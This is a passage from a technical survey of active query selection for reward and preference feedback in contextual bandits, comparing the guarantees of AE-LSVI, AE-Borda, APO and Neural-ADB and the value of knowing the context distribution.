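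The same counting applies to pairs of actions within a context. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the coupon collector's problem to argue that, with K actions, random pairs require on the order of K² log K comparisons, while a learner that chooses its pairs needs only about K log K. Ten actions form 45 pairs, and seeing every pair takes about 198 random draws on average. A sorting procedure such as merge sort ranks all ten with at most 25 noise-free comparisons. It needs fewer because it relies on transitivity, so if a beats b and b beats c, the learner can infer that a beats c without comparing them.

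## How do learners that aim at the worst context choose what to ask?

The gaps are unknown to a learner that aims to reduce W, but it can use the answers so far to calculate how large each gap could still be. It can then ask about the context where this limit is highest. AE-LSVI builds on this idea for reward feedback, and AE-Borda, APO and Neural-ADB build on it for preference feedback. The guarantees of AE-LSVI, AE-Borda and APO rest on the same argument about confidence widths. The proof for Neural-ADB uses a different argument, and one of its steps fails.

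### How confidence widths limit the worst gap

Suppose the learner has a lower limit L(x, a) and an upper limit U(x, a) for every reward, and all the true rewards lie between their limits. Let the policy pick the action with the highest lower limit. The best action in context x earns at most the highest upper limit there, and the policy earns at least the highest lower limit. Therefore

g(x) ≤ w(x) = max over a of U(x, a) − max over a of L(x, a)

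The learner picks the context with the largest w(x) and asks about the action with the highest upper limit there. Take two contexts with two actions each:

| Context | Action | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | b | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | a | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | b | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In context 1, w is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. In context 2, it is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so W is at most 0.60, and the learner asks about action a in context 2. If a good result narrows action a's interval to 0.50–0.80, w in context 2 falls to 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If a bad result narrows it to 0.30–0.50 instead, action b has the highest upper limit, and w is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Either result halves the bound on W.

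Asking about action b in context 1 would not lower the bound on W, even though b has the widest interval in the table. The policy picks a there, and b can be better than a by at most 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. Li and colleagues give this reason for looking at the uncertainty in the value of the best action rather than the uncertainty of each action separately.

In the chosen context, w(x) is at most the width of the interval the learner asks about, because that interval has the highest upper limit and its lower limit is no higher than the highest lower limit. So in every round, this width is an upper bound on the gap in every context, including those the learner has never visited. If these widths shrink, W must shrink too.

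To see that they do, take the linear reward model and write z for the feature vector of a context and action, with length at most 1. Let V be the identity matrix plus the sum of zzᵀ over all questions so far. The width of the interval at z is 2β · s(z), where s(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) and β is a multiplier that depends on the noise and the failure probability. Asking about z multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + s(z)². The determinant cannot grow quickly, since after T questions the d eigenvalues of V add up to at most d + T, and their product is largest when they are all equal. Taking logarithms, and using u ≤ 2 log(1 + u) for u between 0 and 1, gives

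s(z₁)² + … + s(z_T)² ≤ 2d · log(1 + T/d)

The average of s over the T questions is therefore at most √(2d · log(1 + T/d) / T). With d = 10, this bound is 0.30 after 1,000 questions and 0.17 after 4,000. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the bound if not for the logarithm. When earlier answers influence later questions, the standard choice of β grows like √d, so the bound on W is of order d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

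If the final policy uses the highest lower limit from any round, its gap in each context is at most the smallest of the T bounds, and so at most their average.

### AE-LSVI

Li and colleagues' method, active exploration with least-squares value iteration, extends this rule to problems in which an action also affects the next state. The learner has a simulator that it can start from any state. It works backwards from the last step, estimating upper and lower limits for the total reward each action leads to. At each step, it queries the simulator in the state with the largest gap between the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit across actions.

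With only one step, the problem is an ordinary contextual bandit, and the guarantee is that every gap is at most ε once

T ≥ 12β²Γ / ε²

Here Γ, the maximum information gain, is half the logarithm of the largest factor by which T questions can multiply the determinant. In the linear model, Γ is at most (d/2) · log(1 + T/d). By the argument above, the average of s is at most √(3Γ/T), so every gap is at most 2β√(3Γ/T). Setting this bound equal to ε gives the formula for the required T.

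The number of contexts does not appear explicitly in this guarantee. Li and colleagues contrast this with the earlier guarantee for the tokamak method, which covers the average over a given context distribution and requires a number of questions proportional to the cube of the number of contexts. But Γ still depends on the number of contexts when the contexts share no structure, because d is then the number of context-action pairs.

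For H steps, the bound on the largest loss from any starting state is 2√3 · βH(H + 1)√(Γ/T). Going from one step to ten multiplies H(H + 1) by 55, so the same accuracy takes about 3,000 times as many episodes, before allowing for the growth of β with H. The method also makes the strong assumption that, for every bounded guess at future values, the reward plus the expected future value is a function of limited complexity. Li and colleagues point out that assuming this only for the true optimal values would not be enough for a guarantee that grows polynomially in H and d.

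The rule can waste questions on contexts where the best action is already known. If action a has the interval 0.60–0.80 and action b has 0.10–0.50, a must be better and the policy's gap is zero. But w is still 0.20, so once every other context has a smaller w, the learner will return to this one to measure action a more precisely. A tighter limit on the gap is the highest upper limit among the other actions minus the lower limit of the chosen action. Here that is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, so the gap must be zero.

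### AE-Borda

A preference between two actions does not give the reward of either one, so Mehta and colleagues always compare the chosen action with one drawn uniformly at random. An action's Borda score in a context is the probability that it wins this comparison. Each win or loss is a noisy observation of the score, so the argument about widths applies with Borda scores in place of rewards.

In each round, AE-Borda picks the context where the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit on the Borda score are furthest apart. It then compares the action with the highest upper limit in that context against an action drawn at random. In each context, the final policy is pessimistic and picks the action with the highest lower limit from any round.

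So far, the bound limits only the policy's shortfall in Borda score. To bound the shortfall in reward, Mehta and colleagues assume that a reward gap is at most L₁ times the corresponding gap in Borda score. Their linear-case bound of order d · log T/√T is therefore multiplied by L₁. For the squared exponential kernel, which is smooth, (log T)^(d+1) replaces d · log T, where d now counts the numbers that describe a context and action together. If one number describes the context and one describes the action, d = 2 and, ignoring constants, (log T)³/√T drops below 1 only after about 25 million answers.

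The size of L₁ matters a great deal. Mehta and colleagues write that their condition holds if the function turning reward differences into probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/L₁. But a Lipschitz constant limits the slope from above, and the conversion needs a limit from below. Where the function is almost flat, a large difference in reward barely changes the probability of winning. The slope of the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the better action wins. If reward differences can be as large as D, the smallest slope is 1/κ, with

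κ = e^D + 2 + e^(−D)

Taking L₁ = κ makes the condition hold.

| Largest reward difference D | Probability that the better action wins | κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 148 |

Random opponents make this problem worse when most actions are bad. Suppose the two best answers to a prompt have rewards 5 and 4, and nearly all others have reward 0. The best answer beats a typical random opponent with probability 0.993, and the second-best with probability 0.982. It takes about 380 comparisons in total to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference between these probabilities to the size of the difference itself. If the two answers are compared directly, the better one wins with probability 0.73, and about four comparisons give the same relative precision.

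Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for language models, where a random sequence of words is trivially worse than any sensible answer. Their practical version draws opponents from the model as it was before preference training. It estimates uncertainty with dropout, by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output changes. The theorem does not cover dropout estimates, because nothing guarantees that the true values lie within the resulting limits.

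Replacing random opponents with answers from a fixed model does not always solve the problem either. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that a weak opponent can delay learning for a very long time in a related method, which compares the learner's current choice with an answer from a fixed reference model. In their example, two answers have rewards of 10 and 8, and a third has reward 0. If the reference model gives each good answer a probability of only 1 in 10,000, almost every comparison is against the answer with reward 0. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's score then stays at least 0.01 below the best possible for 10,000 rounds. Both the probability and the shortfall are small, and the result is not a lower bound on W because the score is an average over prompts with a penalty for moving away from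 the reference model.

The linear rate of AE-Borda also requires the Borda score to be linear in the same features as the reward. Das and colleagues object that an average of logistic functions is generally not linear. Giving every context-action pair its own feature would make the score linear, but then d equals the number of pairs. Mehta and colleagues checked the related assumption about size numerically and found that the Borda function nearly always had a smaller norm than the reward function. They tested smooth functions drawn from the distribution in their synthetic experiments, so the result gives some support to the bound with a smooth kernel but not to the linear one.

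### Borda winners and Condorcet winners

Das and colleagues describe their target as stricter than AE-Borda's. The Borda winner is the action with the highest Borda score, and the Condorcet winner is the action that beats every other action with probability at least one half. A Condorcet winner is not always a Borda winner, although Das and colleagues write that it is. Suppose a beats b and c with probability 0.55 each, while b beats c with probability 0.95. Then a is the Condorcet winner, but b is the Borda winner.

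| Action | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Action a is the Condorcet winner, but b has the highest Borda score because it wins so often against c. No reward function could produce these numbers, because if a had a higher reward than b, a would beat c more often than b does.

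Both AE-Borda and APO assume a reward function. The action with the highest reward then does best against every opponent, and so also against a random one, which makes the two kinds of winner the same. Both methods therefore aim at the same action, but AE-Borda looks for it by estimating scores against random opponents, while APO estimates differences between chosen pairs.

### APO

Active Preference Optimization (APO) assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce model with rewards that are linear in known features. After each answer, the learner refits the reward weights by maximum likelihood. It then asks about the context and pair of actions with the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the two actions' feature vectors in that context. H is a small multiple of the identity plus the sum of P(1 − P) · zzᵀ over past questions, where P is the probability, under the current estimate, that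 the first action is preferred. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an even comparison and close to zero for a near-certain one.

The rule quickly finds the misleading context that random sampling can miss. In that example, 999 contexts have z = (1, 0) and one has z = (−1/2, √3/2). This calculation omits the P(1 − P) weights, which change the numbers but not the order, and starts with V equal to the identity, so s is 1 for every pair. If the learner breaks the tie by asking about one of the 999, V then has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and s falls to √0.5, or 0.71, in all 999 contexts. In the remaining context, s is √(0.25/2 + 0.75), or 0.94, so the learner asks there next.

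To bound the gap at x, let z be the features of the best action minus those of the policy's action. The final policy picks the action with the highest reward under the average of the weight estimates from all rounds, so the average estimate of the reward difference is zero or negative, while the true difference is g(x). The gap is therefore no larger than the average error in this estimate. Each round's error is at most a constant times √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which cannot exceed its value for the pair the learner asked about. The determinant argument then gives the d√(κ/T) bound on W from the previous section, with a further factor of S^(3/2), where S is the assumed limit on the length of the weight vector. The learner does not need to know κ in advance. The bound grows with √κ rather than with κ as in AE-Borda, which for D = 10 means a factor of 148 instead of 22,000. Das and colleagues argue, but do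 not prove, that √κ is unavoidable when W measures loss in rewards rather than in probabilities. The theorem leaves a numerical constant unspecified, so it gives a rate but not a number that practitioners could use as a safety margin.

The factor κ arises because the learner chooses the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, regardless of how much it can learn from the answer. If one action's reward is higher by 10, an answer carries about 5,500 times less information than it would if the rewards were equal. Such an answer hardly changes H, so the learner can keep choosing the same pair for many rounds.

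For large models, Das and colleagues use a batch version. The learner calculates the uncertainty of every pair once, sends the most uncertain pairs to the labeller and then updates the model. If many prompts have nearly the same feature differences, a batch can consist almost entirely of near-duplicates. The batch version uses V rather than H, and V depends only on the features, so the learner could avoid the duplicates by updating V after picking each pair, without waiting for labels.

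### Planning the questions in advance

If the features are known and the answers are rewards, the learner can plan all its questions before seeing any answer. Let q(z) be the share of the questions that a design gives to feature vector z, and let A be the sum of q(z) · zzᵀ. With noise of variance 1, the variance of the predicted reward at z after T questions is zᵀA⁻¹z/T. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest such variance over all contexts and actions.

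Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the smallest achievable value of the largest zᵀA⁻¹z is d, provided the feature vectors span all d dimensions. The largest value cannot be below d, because the average of zᵀA⁻¹z over the design is the trace of A⁻¹A, which is d. The D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of A, achieves this bound. Moving a tiny share of the budget to a vector z changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate zᵀA⁻¹z − d. At the maximum, no such move can increase the determinant, so zᵀA⁻¹z ≤ d for every z. The D-optimal design therefore also minimizes the largest zᵀA⁻¹z.

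The design depends on the directions of the feature vectors, not on how many contexts share each direction. Suppose the answers in the example with 999 similar contexts were rewards for z. The G-optimal design would give half the budget to the 999 together and half to the single remaining context. With 200 questions, that context would get 100, while random sampling would give it 0.2 on average. APO's rule of asking about the widest pair is related to this design but picks one question at a time. Without the P(1 − P) weights, it picks the question that increases the determinant most.

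Fixing the questions in advance also allows narrower confidence intervals. The prediction errors are then ordinary averages of noise, and the learner only has to make sure that none of N context-action pairs has an unusually large error. For normally distributed noise, with probability at least 1 − δ,

W ≤ 2 · √(2d · log(2N/δ) / T)

With d = 10, 1,000 contexts with two actions each, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 0.30, ignoring the rounding of shares to whole questions. For a learner whose questions depend on earlier answers, the standard value of β is √(d · log(1 + T/d) + 2 log(1/δ)) plus the maximum length of the weight vector. If that maximum is 1, the bound is about 2.3, which is uninformative because rewards between −1 and 1 already limit suboptimality to 2. The first bound's advantage disappears when the number of pairs N is exponential in d, because log N is then of order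 d.

Li and colleagues report the same disadvantage for AE-LSVI. In the linear case, the number of samples required for its guarantee grows as d³, compared with d² for an earlier method that uses a D-optimal design. This again compares only upper bounds. A learner that reacts to the answers can stop asking about clearly bad actions, which a fixed design cannot do, but the bounds above do not reflect that benefit.

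A fixed design is harder to choose for preference feedback because the information in an answer depends on P(1 − P), and P depends on the unknown rewards. If a learner ignores this and chooses its questions using only the vectors z, its largest variance may be as high as κd/T. APO corrects for this dependence as the data arrive by using the estimated rewards in its matrix H.

### Neural-ADB and its eigenvalue bound

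Verma and colleagues replace the linear reward with a neural network. Their features are the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, taken before training. The network must be very wide, with width at least polynomial in T, so that it behaves almost like a linear model in these features.

Neural-ADB picks its context as APO does, by finding the pair with the largest s, but then asks about a different pair in that context. The first action is the one the network currently scores highest, and the second is the rival with the highest upper limit. Another version chooses the rival by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each action from the range of plausible values. Verma and colleagues argue that comparing good actions is more useful than comparing poor ones, which APO may do because it ignores the estimated rewards.

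The stated bound on W is of order √(d̃/T), ignoring logarithms. The effective dimension d̃ is the logarithm of a determinant built from all pairs of actions in the sampled contexts. For a linear model, it is roughly d · log T. If this bound is correct, it would improve on those of AE-Borda and APO by a factor of about √d̃.

The proof relies on a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how well the data cover the direction they cover worst. When this eigenvalue is large, s is small for every pair. Verma and colleagues assume that the expected value of zzᵀ in each round is at most some matrix Σ_max, and conclude that the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least T times that of Σ_max, minus a term for random variation. This does not follow, because an upper bound on the expected value of zzᵀ does not imply a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of V.

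A two-dimensional example shows the failure. Suppose every question has z = (1, 0), although (0, 1) is also possible. Each zzᵀ is at most the identity matrix, so we can take Σ_max to be the identity, whose smallest eigenvalue is 1. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of V is about 828. If V starts as the identity, that eigenvalue is actually 1, because the second component of z is zero in every question. At (0, 1), s is 1, but the theorem's upper bound is 0.035.

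Neural-ADB's own choice of contexts would avoid this sequence, but the theorem does not use that choice. The claim cannot hold for a wide network in any case, because if the network has more parameters than there are questions, some directions in parameter space receive no data and the smallest eigenvalue of V stays at its initial value.

Assuming a lower limit Σ_min instead would make the step valid but would not preserve the improved rate. If the vectors have length at most 1, the d eigenvalues of Σ_min add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. The resulting bound on s is no better than √(d/T), in line with the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. Multiplying by the width of the confidence set contributes another factor of √d̃, which brings the rate in the linear case back to about d/√T. The apparent improvement comes from treating the smallest eigenvalue as independent of the dimension.

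APO's argument does not carry over to Neural-ADB either, because it requires the learner to ask about the widest pair. Choosing the context differently would fix this. For each context, the learner could calculate the most that any rival might beat the network's current favourite by, then pick the context where this number is largest and compare the favourite with that rival. The network scores the favourite at least as high as the rival, so the possible loss is no larger than the uncertainty about their difference, and no other context has a larger possible loss. Returning the policy from the round where this uncertainty is smallest would give a bound of order d̃/√T, apart from the network's approximation error. This shrinks to zero if d̃ grows more slowly than √T, a condition that Verma and colleagues already adopt.

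None of this shows that Neural-ADB performs badly. It means that its stated rate lacks a proof.

### What happens when the model is wrong

The confidence limits hold only if the reward model is correct. Suppose the true reward in each context differs from the best linear approximation by up to 0.01. With a G-optimal design, this error can shift each prediction by as much as 0.01 · √d, because the errors from many questions may all push it in the same direction. With d = 100, predictions can be off by 0.1, plus the original 0.01. The gap can then be as large as 0.22 however many questions the learner asks, even though the calculated widths keep shrinking towards zero.

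Das and colleagues offer a version of APO that drops the linear model and the reward function. It assumes only that the true preference probabilities belong to a known class of functions and that every context has a Condorcet winner. The learner keeps a list of plausible best actions for each context, removes those that another action clearly beats, and stops asking in a context once only one action is left. It therefore avoids the unnecessary questions that AE-LSVI can ask in settled contexts. The loss is now the probability that the best action beats the policy's action, minus one half. The rate is still of order 1/√T, with a factor that depends on the complexity of the class. For the Bradley-Terry-Luce model with linear rewards, the bound is of order κd/√T, which is worse than the original APO's by a factor of √κ.

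A larger class does not help if the features leave out something important. Suppose two groups of patients have identical features but need different doses. Every method in this section treats them as one context. After enough answers from the first group, the calculated width is small for the second group too, so the learner has no reason to ask about it. The final policy gives both groups the same dose, and W over the recorded contexts cannot show the harm to the second group.

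## What does knowing the context distribution save?

A learner that knows the deployment distribution p can use it to decide how many questions to ask in each context. A learner that chooses its own contexts without knowing p has no reason to favour any of them. When contexts arrive at random from p, the result falls between these two cases, because common contexts get more questions even if the learner never learns p. The saving from knowing p therefore depends on whether the baseline is a learner that chooses its contexts without p or one that receives them at random, and on whether the contexts share structure.

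### Sharing out questions between separate contexts

Suppose first that the contexts share nothing and that each has n actions. If a learner asks T questions in a single context, each action gets about T/n answers, and the standard error of each estimated reward is of order √(n/T). The learner cannot reliably separate actions that are closer together than that, so on the hardest reward functions the gap is of order √(n/T). If context j gets a share q_j of the budget, its gap is of order

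√(n / (T · q_j))

Weighting these gaps by their probabilities gives the average:

E_p ≈ √(n/T) · (sum over j of p_j / √q_j)

Raising q_j slightly lowers this sum at the rate p_j / (2 · q_j^(3/2)). In the best design the rate is the same in every context, since otherwise the learner could lower the average by moving questions to the context with the higher rate. So q_j^(3/2) is proportional to p_j, and q_j is proportional to p_j^(2/3). Shahverdikondori and colleagues derive these shares and the resulting average:

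E_p ≈ √(n/T) · (sum over j of p_j^(2/3))^(3/2)

The worst-case gap W depends only on the smallest share. With k contexts, the smallest share is largest when every context gets 1/k, and W is then of order √(nk/T).

The table applies these formulas, ignoring constants, to 10 actions and 10,000 questions. One context has probability 0.9 and ten others have probability 0.01 each.

| Design | Questions in the common context | Questions in each rare context | Average gap | Worst gap |
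|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 909 | 909 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Random arrival | 9,000 | 100 | 0.062 | 0.316 |
| Two-thirds power | 6,676 | 332 | 0.052 | 0.173 |

The two-thirds design beats random arrival on both criteria. Under random arrival, one more question in a rare context lowers the average gap about 9.5 times as much as one more in the common context, so moving questions to the rare contexts lowers both the average gap and the worst gap. Beyond the two-thirds design the criteria conflict, and moving to equal shares lowers the worst gap by about 40 per cent but doubles the average gap.

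A learner can account for both criteria by minimizing the average gap subject to a limit on the worst gap. Each context then gets at least the share that the limit requires, and the two-thirds rule divides the rest among the contexts above that minimum. With a limit of 0.15, the average is 0.053, hardly more than the lowest achievable. With a limit of 0.12, the average is 0.063, which is close to the average under random arrival, but the worst gap is less than 40 per cent of its size under random arrival.

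These formulas assume a large budget. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, but with only 100 questions the formula for a rare context under the two-thirds design gives 1.73. With so few questions, the learner would do better on average to spend all 100 on the common context, which gives an average gap of about 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the two-thirds design.

### Whether reacting to the answers helps

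The two-thirds shares depend only on p, so the learner can set them before it sees any answer. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that a learner which chooses contexts in response to the answers cannot improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They construct a family of reward functions in which every context has two promising actions. One is better than the other by an amount too small to detect reliably with the questions asked in that context, so the answers give the learner little guidance about which context to choose next.

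The proof has a circular step. It bases the size of the difference on the number of questions the learner asks in each context, but that number can depend on the difference. Fixing the differences beforehand, in proportion to 1/√q_j for the two-thirds shares, repairs the step and gives the same rate.

The result also gives a lower bound for the worst-case criterion. If all k contexts are equally likely, the lower bound on the average is of order √(nk/T). W is at least as large as the average under any distribution, so no learner can guarantee a W of smaller order. Equal shares achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor, which arises because all k gaps must be small in the same run.

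On easier reward functions, choosing questions based on earlier answers should help. If one action is clearly best in some context after 50 questions, the learner can use the rest of that context's questions on other contexts. Shahverdikondori and colleagues leave guarantees for such cases to future work.

### How large the gain can be

The ratio of the average gap under random arrival to the average gap under the two-thirds design is

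(sum over j of √p_j) / (sum over j of p_j^(2/3))^(3/2)

The ratio is 1 when all contexts are equally likely, and 1.18 in the table. Gaps shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so at a ratio of 1.18 random arrival needs about 39 per cent more questions to reach the same average gap.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that the largest possible ratio is of order k^(1/4). It occurs when one context is very common and the other k − 1 equally share a total probability of 1/√(k − 1). With 10,001 contexts, the rare ones have a total probability of 0.01, so each has a probability of one in a million. Without the common factor √(n/T), the average is 100 for equal shares, 11.0 for random arrival and 2.8 for the two-thirds design. Using knowledge of p to choose contexts therefore reduces the average by a factor of 3.9 relative to random arrival and about 36 relative to equal shares.

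Most of the advantage over equal shares is thus available to a learner that lets contexts arrive at random. The remaining factor of 3.9 corresponds to about 15 times fewer questions, but only with a very large budget. The proof requires the expected number of questions in each context to exceed 24 · ln(2kT), which under random arrival means more than 700 million questions in total. The constant 24 comes from the proof technique and may be larger than necessary. But a given rare context still comes up only once in a million random questions on average, and until the learner has data on the rare contexts, all of them together can add at most 0.01 to the average loss.

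The learner does not have to choose every context to get the full gain. Suppose it can choose a fraction α of them while the rest arrive at random. Random arrivals already provide context j with a share of (1 − α) · p_j, and the best design tops up the contexts that need more:

q_j = max((1 − α) · p_j, c · p_j^(2/3))

The constant c makes the shares add up to 1. In the table's example, choosing 26 per cent of the contexts is enough to reproduce the two-thirds design exactly. The other 74 per cent arrive at random and provide all the questions the common context needs. Even choosing 10 per cent achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in the average and lowers the worst gap from 0.316 to 0.229. A trial that recruits most of its patients as they arrive could therefore gain a good deal from a small targeted group.

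### Linear rewards when contexts arrive at random

Under a linear reward model, an answer in one context also gives information about others, so counting questions per context is no longer enough. In *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021) study a learner that chooses the actions but not the contexts. They judge its policy by expected suboptimality and note that a bound that holds for every context may be hard to achieve if the contexts that reveal certain feature directions are rare.

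In a simple method, the learner asks about the action with the most uncertain reward in each context that arrives. The uncertainty depends on the features, not the answers. The learner reaches an average loss of ε after about d²/ε² questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 10,000 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. It does not need to know the context distribution p, but it must recalculate the uncertainty after every context, which is difficult when many sites collect data at once or when staff need training for each change of procedure.

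To avoid these updates, the learner must fix its rule for choosing actions in advance. Zanette and colleagues explain that without prior information about the contexts and features, no fixed rule can do much better than picking actions at random. Learning from random actions can require a number of questions that grows exponentially in d. A record of past contexts solves this problem, even if it contains no rewards.

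The method has two stages. A planner goes through the recorded contexts one by one, picks the most uncertain action in each and updates the uncertainty as if that action had been tested. It changes its rule for choosing actions only when the determinant of the feature matrix has doubled, so it uses few distinct rules. A sampler then handles the new contexts. For each one, it picks a random step from the planner's sequence and applies the rule the planner used at that step. The resulting data are similar to what the planner would have collected.

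This fixed procedure also needs about d²/ε² questions. If the number of context-action pairs is small, d² can be replaced by d times the logarithm of that number. The record of past contexts must contain about d²/ε² or d³/ε² entries, depending on the strength of the penalty on large weights in the fitted model. A learner that updates continually and does not know p needs the same order of questions, so the fixed procedure saves only the updates during data collection.

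These counts cover the hardest reward functions. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2022) has a more specific guarantee, also for contexts that arrive at random. "PAC" stands for probably approximately correct, meaning that the policy's average loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As Brunskill and colleagues restate the theorem, the number of questions depends on how hard it is to distinguish the best policy from each alternative π. Let v(π) be the variance, per question, of the estimated difference between their average rewards, and let D(π) be the true difference. The count is proportional to the largest value of

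v(π) / max(ε, D(π))²

over all alternatives, multiplied by a factor of order d at most and by logarithms. A policy that is worse by 0.5 takes 2,500 times fewer questions to rule out than one that is worse by 0.01, if v(π) is the same for both and ε is no larger than 0.01. The total is never more than about d²/ε², and it can be much smaller.

The algorithm behind this guarantee keeps a list of all policies that could still be best. With 3 actions and 20 contexts, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, policies. Brunskill and colleagues know of no version that runs in polynomial time. They also give a variant that chooses its contexts instead of receiving them at random. On some problems, this lowers the bound on the number of questions by a factor of order d, which corresponds to a factor of √d in the average loss. The variant has to keep the same list, so it is equally impractical.

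### Linear rewards when the learner chooses contexts

For their main method, Brunskill and colleagues want a design that a computer can find quickly. Like the G-optimal design, theirs is based on the variance of each predicted reward, zᵀA⁻¹z/T, where A is again the design's average of zzᵀ. They take the largest such variance in each context and average it over p. Leaving out the division by T, the uncertainty measure is

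U = sum over x of p(x) · max over a of φ(x, a)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x, a)

where φ(x, a) is the feature vector of action a in context x. The average loss of the learned policy is at most m · √(U/T). The multiplier m depends on the noise and the failure probability, and it is of order √d or of order √(log of the number of context-action pairs), whichever is smaller.

If contexts arrive at random, U is at least d. In each context, the largest variance is at least the average variance over the actions that the learner tries there. Averaging this lower bound over p gives the average of zᵀA⁻¹z over the whole design, which is always d, as the previous section showed. This argument holds only if the design uses each context with its deployment probability. A learner that chooses its contexts can use them with different probabilities and may achieve a smaller U.

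Brunskill and colleagues write C_B for the smallest U that any design achieves on a bandit problem B. C_B is at most d, because the G-optimal design from the previous section keeps every variance, and so the average variance, at or below d. Their bound on E_p is therefore of order m · √(C_B/T), compared with m · √(d/T) for random arrival.

Finding the best list of exactly T questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Choosing shares of the budget instead of whole questions makes the problem tractable. For each context, introduce a number t_x and minimize the sum of p(x) · t_x, subject to

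t_x ≥ φ(x, a)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x, a) for every action a

This condition holds exactly when the matrix with A and t_x as its diagonal blocks and φ(x, a) as its off-diagonal block has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in the shares and in t_x, so minimizing a linear function under such conditions is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time.

The learner then draws its T context-action pairs at random from the optimized design. An unlucky draw could leave some feature direction almost uncovered. To prevent this, the theorem requires the design to give every pair at least half the share it would get under a nearly G-optimal design, which weakens the guarantee by only a constant factor. The guarantee also requires T to be at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors. The choice of pairs doesn't depend on the outcomes, so a drug trial could treat many patients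 at once.

### The instance with rare contexts

Brunskill and colleagues use the earlier example of one very common context and d − 1 rare ones to show how much smaller than d the constant can be. Context 1 has probability 1 − (d − 1)/d², and each of the others has probability 1/d². Action 1 has reward θ_x in context x, and every other action has reward θ_1 in every context. The true value of θ_1 is 0, and the other weights are all 1. Every action is therefore equally good in context 1, but only action 1 is optimal in the rare contexts.

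Each feature vector picks out a single weight, so if a share z_x of the questions measures θ_x, the variance of its estimate is 1/z_x, again before dividing by T. The best design asks about θ_1 at least as often as about any other weight, and U becomes the sum of p_x/z_x. Setting the rates of improvement p_x/z_x² equal gives shares proportional to √p_x, and

C_B = (sum over x of √p_x)²

Each rare context has √p_x = 1/d, so the d − 1 rare contexts together add less than 1 to the sum. The common context also adds less than 1. The sum is therefore below 2, and C_B is below 4 for every d. With random arrival, U = d in this example, so the bound for chosen contexts is smaller by a factor of order √d.

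Brunskill and colleagues argue that a G-optimal design does not achieve this saving. The design minimizes only the largest variance, and all the feature vectors play the same role in this problem, so it gives every weight a share of 1/d. The variance is then d in every context, including the common one that makes up nearly all of deployment. The average variance is therefore also d, and the bound on E_p is no better than for random arrival.

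This argument is about an upper bound, and the actual losses on this problem are quite different. The policy cannot lose anything in the common context, because all its actions have the same reward. In a rare context, it errs only if the estimate of θ_x falls below the estimate of θ_1. The difference between these estimates has variance (1/z_x + 1/z_1)/T. For d = 50, the sum in parentheses is 50 + 50 = 100 under the G-optimal design and 98.5 + 2 = 100.5 under the square-root design. With 1,000 questions and normally distributed noise, both designs pick the wrong action in a given rare context in about 0.08 per cent of runs.

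On these rewards, the design that uses p is no better than the G-optimal design, which does not use p. Choosing contexts is still much better than letting them arrive at random. Under random arrival, the same calculation gives 2,500 + 1 = 2,501, so the learner needs about 25 times as many questions to estimate the difference with the same precision.

Knowing p would matter more if the common context also required a difficult decision. Suppose each context instead offers a choice between an action with reward θ_x and one whose reward the learner already knows. A large error in the estimate of θ_1 could then reduce the reward in 98 per cent of uses. The G-optimal design allocates only 2 per cent of its questions to θ_1, compared with about 50 per cent for the square-root design.

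### Why the two papers find different powers

When contexts share nothing, both papers address how to divide questions among the contexts. Shahverdikondori and colleagues get shares proportional to p_j^(2/3), while Brunskill and colleagues get shares proportional to √p_j on their example. The two-thirds power comes from minimizing the sum of p_j/√q_j, since a standard error is proportional to 1/√q_j, whereas the square root comes from minimizing the sum of p_j/q_j, since a variance is proportional to 1/q_j.

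More generally, we can minimize the average of the standard error raised to a power s. The best shares are then proportional to p_j^(2/(2+s)), which is p_j^(2/3) for s = 1 and p_j^(1/2) for s = 2. As s grows, large errors count for more and the shares approach equality, which is the best design for the worst case. Averaging variances (s = 2) therefore gives shares closer to the worst-case design than averaging standard errors (s = 1) does.

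The difference affects the claimed saving of √d. The table uses the version of the 50-context problem in which every context has an action with a known reward. Multiplying variances by T and standard errors by √T removes the budget from the table.

| Design | Share of the common context | Average variance | Average standard error | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrival | 0.980 | 50 | 1.97 | 50 |
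| G-optimal | 0.020 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Square root | 0.503 | 3.9 | 1.58 | 9.9 |
| Two-thirds power | 0.788 | 5.8 | 1.40 | 15.2 |

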